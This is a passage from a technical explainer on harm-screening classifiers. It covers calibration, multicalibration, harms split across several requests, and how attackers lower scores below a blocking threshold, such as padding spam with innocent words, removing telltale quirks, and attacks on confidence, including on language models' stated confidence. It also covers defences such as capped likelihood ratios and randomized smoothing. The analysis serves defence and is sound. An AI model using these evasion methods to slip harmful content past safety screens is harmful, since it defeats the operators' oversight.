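In the example, the upper bound is about 0.51, so an evaluator who knew only the mean and the variance could place the regret between 0.064 and 0.51. Grouping loss matters most when the average risk is close to the threshold. If the average risk equals the threshold, $V_{\min}$ is zero and any variance causes regret.

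The variance is hard to measure because an evaluator sees whether each input was harmful, not its true risk. The estimator that Perez-Lebel and colleagues use comes from an earlier paper, *Beyond calibration* (2022). It divides the inputs in each score range into regions with similar features and compares the frequency of harm between regions. It misses differences within a region, so it finds only part of the grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the estimator to language models' confidence in their own answers.

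### When recalibration is enough

Total regret is the sum of regret from miscalibration and regret from grouping, and recalibration removes only the first. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether estimates of the two parts could predict which remedy a model needed. They ran six pretrained hate-speech classifiers on 14 datasets, with 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, including 0.05, and compared nine ways of improving the decisions.

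Five of the methods were recalibration methods, which change only the mapping from scores to probabilities. The other four also used the model's internal representation of the text: fine-tuning of the last layer, two kinds of tree ensemble trained on the representation and the score, and the researchers' own method, GLAR. GLAR uses a small decision tree to split each score range into at most five regions, then replaces the score with the frequency of harm in its region. In the example, a successful split would replace 0.04 with 0.02 for the first kind and 0.22 for the second.

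Isotonic regression is a standard recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve to the scores. The estimated miscalibration regret predicted the gain from this method with an $r^2$ of 0.88, while ECE and three other calibration measures predicted it very poorly. The estimated grouping regret predicted the further gain from the other four methods with an $r^2$ of about 0.5, while calibration errors, the Brier score and the AUC had at most 0.1. The sum of the two estimates predicted the whole gain from fine-tuning with an $r^2$ of 0.83, compared with 0.6 for the miscalibration estimate alone.

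An operator can first estimate how much of the regret comes from miscalibration and how much from grouping. If most of it comes from miscalibration, isotonic regression is usually enough. It was at least ten times faster than the other recalibration methods, and none of them led to better decisions. If most of the regret comes from grouping, more sophisticated recalibration will not help, and the operator needs a method that uses the input again. Fine-tuning and the tree ensembles brought the largest gains, but one of the ensembles took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. GLAR took less computing time but brought smaller gains. If both estimates are low and the decisions still cause too much loss, the remaining option is to collect more informative evidence.

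A low estimate of the grouping regret is weaker evidence than a high one. The estimator finds only differences that a small tree can detect in the model's own representation, and the actual gains tended to be larger than it predicted. The datasets also included no attacker searching for regions the tree had missed.

### Multicalibration

GLAR is a simple form of multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent discrimination. A lender that scores every member of a community at the community's average chance of repayment is perfectly calibrated for that community, yet turns away all the members who would reliably repay.

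The definition of multicalibration starts with a collection of tests that each pick out a group of inputs, such as "messages in French that contain a link", and these groups can overlap. Scores are multicalibrated if, within every group and at every score, the frequency of harm is close to the score. The basic algorithm looks for a group and a score where the frequency differs too much from the score, changes the score of those inputs to the observed frequency, and repeats until it finds no large difference.

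In the example, suppose one test selects the riskier kind of input and another selects every input. The algorithm first raises the score of the riskier hundred to 0.22. The remaining 900 inputs still have a score of 0.04, but only 2% of them are harmful, so the algorithm lowers their score to 0.02. The first correction reduces the average squared error by 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.00324 and the second by 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.00036. Together they remove 0.0036, the whole grouping loss. Because every correction reduces the squared error, the process must end.

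Multicalibration prevents a harm described in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022), where using the model is worse for a subgroup than having no model. The riskier hundred are such a subgroup. Allowing them costs 22 × 19 = 418, while blocking them all without consulting a model costs 78.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models. Engineers choose a set of features, and the algorithm finds the groups itself. It trains a set of decision trees on those features and the current score, uses the trees to correct the score, and repeats until the error on held-out data stops falling. In live experiments, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it improved the ECE for 86% and the log score for 89%. Platt scaling uses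 only the score, so part of the advantage may come from the extra information in the features. These figures measure the quality of the probabilities, not the cost of decisions at a low threshold.

The choice of groups can matter even after a first round of multicalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) predicts whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, are correct. It first multicalibrates the predictions by topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted accuracy of 70–80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and the actual accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated.

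The researchers then divided these answers according to the model's written reasoning. Only 50.0% were correct where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. A user who accepts any answer scored as at least 70% likely to be correct would have accepted both kinds. This comparison rests on fewer than a hundred answers, but across four sets of questions, adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. It also helped in a separate test on detecting unsafe responses.

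### Groups that the tests cannot describe

Multicalibration protects only the groups its tests can pick out. If the tests cover language, length and topic, but the 100 riskier inputs differ from the other 900 in some other way, all 1,000 can score 0.04 and still pass every test. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) raises this objection and looks for additional groups in the model's learned representation.

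Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that protecting every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample. They therefore restrict the guarantee to groups that a chosen class of computations can identify and that make up at least a minimum share of the population.

More groups can also require more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples when the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data. With a fixed number of groups, as with ordinary calibration, the rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as much.

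This result weights each group's error by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weakest for rare groups. Even with a total error of 0.001, the score could underestimate the risk by 0.20 in a group that makes up 0.5% of traffic. The most dangerous inputs to a screening system may well be that rare.

An attacker can also change the mixture of inputs. Multicalibrated scores can stay calibrated on a new population without retraining, but Ye and Li show that this depends on how well the class of tests can represent the change in the mixture. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) gives one formal version of this condition, which requires that multiplying any test in the class by the ratio of new to old frequencies produces a test that is also in the class. If the attacker sends only the riskier kind of input, the ratio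 is 10 for that kind and 0 for the others. A class that contains a test for the riskier kind can represent this ratio.

This guarantee also assumes that inputs with the same content are harmful as often as before, which is false when an attacker adds only harmful ones. In the example, 61% of the riskier kind are harmful after the attack, so the corrected score of 0.22 is too low, but the system would still block them. The corrected score of 0.02 leaves less room for error, because adding just 29 harmful inputs that look like the low-risk 900 would make 47 of 929 harmful. That is just over 5%, so the system should then block the whole group.

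### Harm divided among several inputs

So far, each input has been harmful or harmless on its own. A person can also send several inputs whose combined effect matters, and the system has to decide on each as it arrives.

Deciding on each input separately is optimal under three conditions. First, the total cost must be the sum of a cost for each input that depends only on that input and the decision about it. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the inputs are related, so minimising each expected cost minimises the expected total. Second, each probability must use all the evidence so far, including earlier inputs from the same person. Third, a decision must not change what people send next.

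Costs do not add when harms complement one another. Suppose a person sends two requests, and there is an 8% chance that they intend to combine the answers to cause a harm that costs 19. Either answer alone is useless for this purpose. If the person is harmless, each blocked request costs 1. The expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow both requests | 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 |
| Block one request | 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 |
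| Block both requests | 0.92 × 2 = 1.84 |

The best policy is to block exactly one request. A system that counts only the harm each answer could do alone would allow both. Assigning half the harm to each request does not help either. The loss from a miss is then 9.5, so the threshold rises to 1/10.5, or about 0.095, and the system still allows both because 0.08 is lower.

The system can decide correctly by considering how much more harm the current request would make possible, given what it has already allowed. Once the person has the first answer, the second completes the harm, so a miss causes the full harm of 19 and the threshold is 0.05. The system therefore blocks the second request. If it had already blocked the first, the second could do no harm and the system should allow it.

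The opposite error occurs when either answer is enough to cause the whole harm. Blocking only one request then prevents none of it. With the same numbers, allowing both still costs 1.52 and blocking both costs 1.84, so the system should allow both. A system that counted the full harm against each request separately would block both.

Even when costs do add, ignoring the history can make each probability wrong. Suppose that after one request, the risk that a user is harmful is 3%, or odds of 3/97. The next request is ten times as common among harmful users as among harmless ones, so the odds rise to 30/97, a risk of about 24%. If granting the request to a harmful user would cause harm, the system should block it, and allowing it carries a regret of about 3.7.

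A system without memory can miss the risk that requests pose in combination. If about 0.3% of users are harmful and each of two requests is ten times as common among them as among other users, either request alone implies a risk of about 3%. The system allows both, although together they imply a risk of 24%.

The factor of ten has to compare harmful and harmless users who have already sent the first request. Two requests on the same subject often come together for innocent reasons. If harmless users who send the first request are just as likely as harmful ones to send the second, the second adds no evidence and the risk stays at 3%. Multiplying by ten anyway would count the same evidence twice and block people for an ordinary interest in a subject.

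The threshold should apply to the probability that the current request leads to harm. A high risk that the user is harmful doesn't justify blocking everything they send, because answering their innocuous requests does no harm.

A score that ignores earlier requests can also have grouping loss. Among requests scored at 3% from their text alone, the average risk can be 3% even though those that follow a suspicious request are much riskier. Multicalibration can correct this only if some of its tests use earlier requests, because the current text doesn't show which requests belong to the riskier group.

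## Altering an input until its score falls below the threshold

An attacker who can choose which inputs to send can usually also alter them. A spammer can pad an advertisement with ordinary words, and a fraudster can route a payment through accounts with a good history. If the change lowers the score below the threshold without reducing the harm, the system allows an input it should have blocked.

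Some changes lower the score because they remove the harm. A phishing email without its link to a fake login page can no longer steal a password, so its true risk has fallen and the lower score is correct. Other changes only reduce the harm. If a change cuts the cost of a miss from 19 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and the system should now allow an input with a true risk of 0.08. The attacker's budget $B$ is the furthest an attacker can lower an input's score, in log-odds, without making the input less harmful.

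It can be hard to say which kind of change has occurred. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge payment attracts attention and make several smaller ones instead. Each smaller payment does less harm than the huge one, but together they can do just as much.

### The distance to the threshold

Write $\text{logit}(p)$ for the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If an input's score equals its true risk $p$, the attacker has to lower the score by

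$$\text{logit}(p) - \text{logit}(t^*)$$

to reach the threshold. These are the distances in the screening system with $K = 20$ and $t^* = 0.05$:

| True risk $p$ | Log-odds | Distance to the threshold | Factor by which the odds must fall | Regret if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 2.10 | 8.1 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 5.14 | 171 | 17 |

Inputs of moderate risk are therefore the easiest to hide. An attacker with a budget of 2.5 can hide the first two inputs but not the third. Hiding either one causes a smaller expected loss than hiding an input at 0.90 would, but the operator chose a low threshold to catch such inputs. A budget of $\ln 19$, or 2.94, is enough to hide every input with a true risk below one half. Against an attacker with this budget, the threshold of 0.05 catches no more inputs than a threshold of one half would catch if the inputs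 were unaltered.

### The worst regret for a given budget

The budget also limits how much regret the attacker can cause on any one input. This limit follows directly from the definitions above, not from a published source.

An attacker with budget $B$ can hide an input only if its log-odds are less than $B$ above those of the threshold. In terms of odds, the highest risk that can be hidden, $p_{\max}$, satisfies

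$$\frac{p_{\max}}{1-p_{\max}} = e^B\,\frac{t^*}{1-t^*}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max} = \frac{t^* e^B}{1-t^*+t^* e^B}.$$

The regret from allowing an input is $K(p-t^*)$, which grows with $p$, so the worst case is at $p_{\max}$. Substituting, and using $K t^* = c_{FP}$, gives

$$R_{\max} = K(p_{\max}-t^*) = c_{FP}\,\frac{(e^B-1)(1-t^*)}{1-t^*+t^*e^B}.$$

For $B = 2.5$, the attacker can hide risks of up to 0.39 and cause a regret of up to 6.8. Here are the limits for three budgets, with a false alarm costing 1:

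| Budget $B$ | Highest hidden risk, $t^* = 0.05$ | Worst regret, miss costs 19 | Worst regret, miss costs 999 | $e^B - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 16.7 | 128 | 147 |

As the cost of a miss rises, the threshold falls, and so does the highest risk that the attacker can hide. The worst regret therefore approaches $c_{FP}(e^B-1)$ instead of growing without limit. When a miss costs 999, the threshold is 0.001, and an attacker with a budget of 2.5 can hide risks only up to about 0.012. A miss costs 53 times as much as before, but the worst regret rises only from 6.8 to 11.0. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms, because the system now blocks every input with a score above 0.001.

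For large budgets the worst regret approaches $c_{FN}$, since at that point the attacker can hide an input that is almost certainly harmful.

The formula assumes that correct decisions have zero cost, that the threshold stays fixed, and that the score equals the true risk before the attacker alters the input. If the model already underestimates the log-odds by up to $A$, the attacker needs a smaller change, and $A + B$ replaces $B$. An overconfident model's error can therefore cover much of the distance from the true risk to the threshold before any attack.

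It also assumes that every input of a given kind is altered, harmful or not. An attacker who knows which inputs are harmful will alter only those. The harmless ones keep their high scores, so the system still blocks them and incurs the cost of false alarms as well as misses. The extra cost per input of that kind is $p\,c_{FN}$, which exceeds the regret in the formula by $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. With $B = 2.5$ and a threshold of 0.05, the worst case rises from 6.8 to 7.4.

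### Adding innocent words to spam

Spam filters are the simplest example of where the budget comes from. A naive Bayes filter treats the words of a message as independent within each class, so it adds up their log-odds. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones.

Suppose each added word is 1.5 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each one then lowers the log-odds of spam by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A spammer needs two such words to bring a message with a score of 0.10 below the threshold, six for a score of 0.30 and thirteen for 0.90, and the advertisement stays intact. If the message can keep growing and the designer has not capped the evidence that words can contribute, there is no limit to how far the spammer can lower the log-odds.

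Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this on filters trained with mail that Hotmail users had labelled. They got half of the blocked spam past the filters by adding a modest number of words, and noted that less blatant spam may need even fewer. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using random words. Words that were common in news articles or ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and an attacker could choose them without access to the filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed far fewer words.

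The more accurate of Lowd and Meek's two filters was also much easier to defeat with test messages, because it gave some words large negative weights. Those weights helped it recognise legitimate mail, but they also meant that each such word an attacker added lowered the log-odds of spam further. Retraining on disguised spam restored both filters to roughly their original performance against the word lists used in that spam. Lowd and Meek say they can only hope that operators retrain faster than spammers find new lists.

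Rios Insua and colleagues trained a naive Bayes spam filter that took the costs of errors into account, then attacked it by adding one word typical of legitimate mail to each spam message. The share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50% on average, although it varied widely between repetitions. The false-alarm rate didn't change because the attack left legitimate mail alone, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked mail would have missed the attack.

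### Why an exact probability gives no protection

An attacker can defeat even a model that returns the exact probability of harm, so replacing a crude naive Bayes filter with a more accurate model does not rule out this attack.

Imagine 11,000 emails that are alike except for a formatting quirk left by a popular mailing tool. Of these, 9,000 are harmful and 2,000 are harmless. The quirk appears in 8,991 of the harmful emails and in 1,000 of the harmless ones:

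| | Harmful | Harmless | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the quirk | 8,991 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Without the quirk | 9 | 1,000 | 0.009 |

The system blocks the first row and allows the second, which is the best it can do. The spammers then remove the quirk from all their messages. Of the 10,000 emails now without it, 9,000 are harmful, so the true risk has risen to 0.90. The model still returns 0.009, and the system allows them all, with a regret of 17 each. It also still blocks the 1,000 harmless emails that have the quirk.

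Removing the quirk lowered the log-odds by 6.9, more than the 5.14 needed to bring a risk of 0.90 below the threshold. The model's probability was accurate for the original emails because it reflected how often each kind of sender had left the quirk in. It stopped being accurate once spammers had a reason to remove the quirk. Rios Insua and colleagues note more generally that machine learning usually assumes the same distribution in training and in use, an assumption attackers have an incentive to violate.

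Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, work out when this can happen to the best possible classifier for two equally common classes with known distributions. This classifier assigns each input to the class in which it is more probable. Suppose the inputs have discrete features, almost every member of one class has the same value of some feature, and every combination of features has at least some probability in the other class. Changing that one feature by a single step then flips the decision for almost every member of the first class. The quirk in the example works the same way, since nearly all harmful emails have it and many harmless ones don't.

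They prove a similar result for continuous inputs. If one class has almost no variation in some direction, while the other varies in every direction, almost any member of the first class is extremely close to the boundary. A tiny step in that direction makes the input nearly impossible for its own class but still possible for the other. If the two classes have the same spread in every direction and their centres are far apart, an attacker has to move an input about half the distance between the centres. Neither result depends on the number of dimensions. The theorems concern equal costs, but unequal costs only shift the boundary by a constant in log-odds, which doesn't protect the classifier when a tiny change to the input can move the log-odds by any amount.

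To test this on realistic images, Richardson and Weiss fitted probability models to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then sampled new images from the models, so they knew the exact distributions and could compute the optimal classifier. When they made the distributions strongly asymmetric, changing the classifier's answer from "male" to "female" took an average change of 0.9 on their scale, which is almost invisible. With symmetric distributions it took 3.3, enough to change the face visibly. The attacker then nearly has to turn the image into a real example of the other class, much like a phisher who has to delete the link.

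On all 15 symmetric datasets, however, standard neural networks reached high accuracy but remained vulnerable to small changes to the input, even though the optimal classifier was robust. Training on more images, up to a million, did not make them significantly more robust. A support vector machine, which tries to keep the boundary far from the training examples, learned a robust classifier from the same data. So a successful attack may exploit either the data distribution itself or a fault in what the model has learned, and better training can fix only the fault.

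According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input. This seems to contradict the point above, but the textbook defines adversarial examples differently. It assumes that each input has one correct label and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gets that label wrong. An optimal classifier that has seen every possible input never does. In screening, the same text can come from a harmful or a harmless sender, and attackers change how often each of them sends it. The textbook also shows that adversarial examples can exist when the data don't cover every input, and attackers can search for them among the inputs left out.

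### Attacks designed to raise the cost

An attacker who wants to do the most damage should aim for costly mistakes, which need not be the most frequent ones. Hartnett and colleagues tested this on 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, 100 of which they randomly chose to treat as sensitive. Mistaking a sensitive category for an ordinary one was assigned a cost of 200, the reverse mistake a cost of 5, and errors within either group a cost of 1 or 2. The networks had been trained to resist small changes to images, and the attacker knew the costs.

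Two of the attacks pushed each image towards a particular wrong category, either a random one or one that would make the mistake expensive. The third, which the researchers call the maxi-min attack, made the cheapest available decision look as expensive as possible. With two classes, this pushes the score to the threshold, where blocking and allowing have the same expected cost. These are the average costs per image for a network that picks the most likely category and for one that picks the category with the lowest expected cost:

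| Attack | Most likely category | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 2.38 |
| Random wrong category | 8.44 | 2.94 |
| Costly wrong category | 8.45 | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 13.94 | 3.50 |

The cost-sensitive rule still had a much lower average cost under every attack, although it was less accurate. The maxi-min attack caused fewer errors than the two attacks aimed at a wrong category but did more damage, so ranking the attacks by accuracy would have put them in the wrong order. The ordinary network was 60% accurate under the maxi-min attack, compared with 57% under the other two, but its average cost was about two thirds higher.

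When the attacker used a calibrated copy of the network, the maxi-min attack raised the cost of the uncalibrated cost-sensitive rule from 3.50 to 4.16. Calibrating the defender's probabilities as well lowered the cost to 3.39. Calibrating the defender slightly raised the cost of the other attacks, from between 2.9 and 3.0 to about 3.2, and made almost no difference on unaltered images.

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because the attacks in the table adjusted each image in only ten steps, and attacks with 100 or 200 steps were often considerably stronger. With more steps, the maxi-min attack also became less effective relative to the others against the cost-sensitive rule. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on how much computing power the attacker has, and the size of the costs depends on a largely arbitrary cost table.

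### Attacks on confidence

In newer experiments, attacks change the model's probabilities but not its top answer. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors accuracy gets no warning.

Whether it is more dangerous for an attack to raise or lower a model's confidence in its top answer depends on the threshold. An input with a harm score of 0.20 has "harmless" as its top answer, with 80% confidence. Raising that confidence above 95% gets the input past a threshold of 0.05. Attacks that lower confidence matter more for systems with high thresholds. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster whose fraud score falls from 99% to 60%. A bank that automatically refuses payments only above 90% would have to send the payment to a person for review or let it through, while a system with a threshold of 0.05 would still block it.

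Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested both raising and lowering the confidence of image classifiers by making small changes to the images and watching the reported probabilities. For one network with 88% accuracy, lowering the confidence reduced its average from 92% to 47% and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.540. Raising the confidence brought the average to 99.6% but increased the ECE only to 0.124. On another dataset, where the network was 97% accurate, raising the confidence lowered the ECE from 0.035 to 0.028.

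If a model is always 100% confident, its ECE is one minus its accuracy, which is small for an accurate model. A screening model is usually right when it classifies an input as harmless, because most inputs are harmless. ECE is therefore a poor way to detect the attack that matters most at a low threshold.

Raising confidence took more queries than lowering it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it as far as it would go, to about 99%. At least part of the gap arises because the rise was a larger change in log-odds, about 2.4 compared with about 0.9 for the fall, which ended at 78%. From 80%, the two changes in log-odds are closer in size, and the attack needed 6.5 queries to lower the confidence and 9.8 to raise it. An input of moderate risk starts from this lower confidence, so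 the extra difficulty near 100% gives it little protection.

These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector perfectly separated unaltered images from those altered by an ordinary attack that changes the top answer. It did hardly better than chance (AUC 0.52) against an attack that raised confidence using only queries, but much better (AUC 0.94) when the attacker had used the network's internal gradients.

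Dang and colleagues extended the attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as bank accounts, partly by their links to other items. The attacker could add or remove only links to the item under attack, as a fraudster might by making payments to trusted accounts. The strongest attack lowered the model's confidence by an average of 36 percentage points and left the top answer unchanged in all 100 trials. Changing links at random lowered confidence by 24 points. The main attack requires full access to the model, but the random result suggests that an attacker without it could still lower confidence considerably.

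Dang and colleagues' confidence-raising attack increased ECE in 13 of 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, left it unchanged in one and reduced it in six. They also present a theorem that more accurate models have a larger ECE under attack, whether the attack raises or lowers confidence. This makes sense when the attack lowers confidence, since an accurate model then becomes very underconfident. It can't be right for the usual ECE when the attack raises confidence, because a model that is always correct and always certain has no calibration error.

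Training on altered images offers some protection. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) tested 23 image classifiers trained this way and found that they tended to be underconfident, which made them robust to attacks that raise confidence. The protection was incomplete, and underconfidence also causes false alarms when the threshold is low. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that such training neglects attacks that lower confidence, and adds examples of them to the training data.

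Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers are vulnerable too. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions, added typing errors or inserted extra text into the instructions, looking for versions that made the model less confident. Average confidence fell by up to 30%, and the answers often changed. Most defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. The models they tested are now old and the attacks only lowered confidence, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current screening models. But the attacker needed only the model's stated confidence, which any system that displays its scores reveals.

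## Limiting how far an altered input can move the score

The attacker's budget $B$ depends partly on the model. If adding one innocent word can subtract 4 from a message's log-odds, that word alone is often enough to hide the message. Some defences therefore limit how much a small change to the input can move the score.

### Capping the evidence from each observation

The oldest of these defences comes from classical statistics. A probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses by multiplying likelihood ratios, one for each observation. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can override all the others. Huber's remedy was to replace each ratio with

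$$\max\bigl(c',\ \min(c'',\ p_1(x)/p_0(x))\bigr),$$

where $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ are the probabilities of the observation under the two hypotheses, here "harmful" and "harmless", and $c'$ and $c''$ are fixed lower and upper caps.

The caps depend on how much contamination the designer wants to tolerate. If a phrase appears in 50% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 50. If up to 5% of each kind of message can be arbitrary, then at worst the phrase appears in 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95% of harmless messages and 0.95 × 50% = 47.5% of harmful ones. This gives a ratio of 8.0, the upper cap. The same calculation for messages without the phrase raises their ratio from 0.51 to 0.56, the lower cap.

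Huber proved that the capped test has the best worst-case error rates under this kind of contamination. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) modifies the test so that the designer can fix the false-alarm rate in advance. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses how to corrupt each observation after seeing the earlier ones.

The caps slow detection when no input has been altered. In the example, each uncontaminated harmful message adds an average of 1.61 to the log-likelihood ratio without caps, but only 0.75 with them. To reach a ratio of 100 to 1, the uncapped test needs about three messages and the capped test about six. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, reduce this delay with a test that estimates the harmful distribution from past observations and updates the caps as the estimate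 changes. When the permitted false-alarm rate is very low, it detects harm about as fast as a test given the distribution from the start. This speed result assumes that the harmful distribution stays fixed, but an attacker can change it.

Huber's test also requires knowing the two original distributions. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) points out that the test becomes meaningless if the designer substitutes the observed frequencies from a small sample, because any value seen in only one class then has a likelihood ratio of zero or infinity.

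### What a cap gains and loses on a single input

The same idea applies to the features of a single input if the model adds up a log-likelihood ratio for each feature, as a naive Bayes filter does. If the designer limits each ratio to between $-k$ and $k$, changing one feature moves the score by at most $2k$, and changing $m$ features moves it by at most $2km$.

Suppose 1% of messages are harmful. A weak clue is 2.5 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones, a strong clue is 50 times as common, and a strong sign of innocence is 50 times as common in harmless ones. The attacker can change two features. With $k = 1$, no feature can multiply or divide the odds by more than about 2.7, and the attacker's budget is at most 4.

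| Message | Score without caps | Score with $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weak clues | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The same message, with two clues replaced by strong signs of innocence | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| One strong clue, unaltered | 0.34 | 0.027 |
| Three weak clues and one strong sign of innocence, unaltered | 0.003 | 0.055 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the cap defeats the attack in the second row but causes the wrong decision on the honest messages in the last two rows. Allowing the message with one strong clue has a regret of 5.7, and blocking the last message has a regret of 0.94. Recalibration can't fully fix this, because the capped model gives a clue with a ratio of 3 the same weight as one with a ratio of 50. Capping therefore works well when the evidence is spread over many weak clues, and badly when one feature is enough to identify the harm.

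Capping each feature's effect is not enough if the attacker can change as many features as they like. If each word can lower the log-odds by at most 1, a spammer who adds a hundred innocent words can still lower them by 100. The designer also has to limit the total or ignore the most extreme terms. *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) studies a classifier that drops a few of the largest and a few of the smallest terms and uses the rest. It proves that, as the number of features grows, no classifier does better against an attacker who can change a limited number of them. An earlier method, from Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani's *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021), first filters out the features that are easiest to exploit.

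If the message in the first row has only those eight features, dropping the two highest and two lowest terms leaves four weak clues and a score of 0.28 both before and after the attack. But the same procedure would delete the only clue in the third message.

### Randomized smoothing

Neural networks don't simply add up separate features, so these bounds don't apply to them. Randomized smoothing gives a bound for any classifier whose input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image:

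1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and return the most common answer.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower confidence bound $p_A$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, certify that the majority answer can't change within a distance of $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

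Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $r$ too. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many answers can change. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move. The majority answer's share then falls from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\bigr),$$

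which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

The certificate is statistical and takes a lot of computing. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to reach 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the lower bound on that answer's probability stays slightly below one, so with the paper's $\sigma$ of 0.25 the standard method can't certify a radius above about 0.95.

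A majority vote can certify the wrong decision for a cost-sensitive rule. If the classifier labels 20% of the noisy copies harmful, the majority answer is "harmless". With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certificate guarantees that this answer stays the same under any change to the input of up to 0.42. But a system with a blocking threshold of 0.05 should have blocked the input, because 20% is above that threshold.

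Kumar and colleagues solve this problem by averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, then certifying that the average stays above a threshold the user chooses. The worst-case formula is the same, with the average score in place of $p_A$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an average harm score of 0.20 stays above 0.05 for input changes of up to 0.40, and an average of 0.90 does so for changes of up to 1.46. An attacker who can change the input by at most $\sigma$ can lower the first score by at most 2.0 in log-odds and the second by at most 1.7, so smoothing limits $B$ for such an attacker.

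Kumar and colleagues also derive a stronger certificate from the distribution of the scores. If every noisy copy scores exactly 0.55, moving the cloud of copies can't change the average, but the simple formula still has to allow for the possibility that the scores are a mixture of zeros and ones. On two standard image datasets, the stronger certificate covered significantly more images at a given distance. Kumar and colleagues warn that neither certificate guarantees calibration, which the operator still has to check.

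### Certificates for unequal costs

Most work on certified robustness treats all errors alike. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) introduced a version that counts only the errors an attacker would want to cause, weighted by their cost. The method calculates, without using noise, an outer bound on everything the network could output if each pixel changed by a limited amount. It certifies an image if no costly answer can get the highest score within that bound. Training then penalises the network for images that lack a certificate, in proportion to the cost.

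With a network trained for general robustness, 10.08% of handwritten fours had no certificate against being read as nines. Training against that one error reduced the figure to 1.02%, and the ordinary error rate fell from 3.39% to 3.00%. In a test loosely based on cheque forgery, only changes to a larger digit had a cost, equal to the square of the difference. The average certified cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. But the bounds were practical only for small networks, and Zhang and Evans describe their models as toys.

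Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extend the idea to larger networks. With more than two classes, the standard smoothing radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

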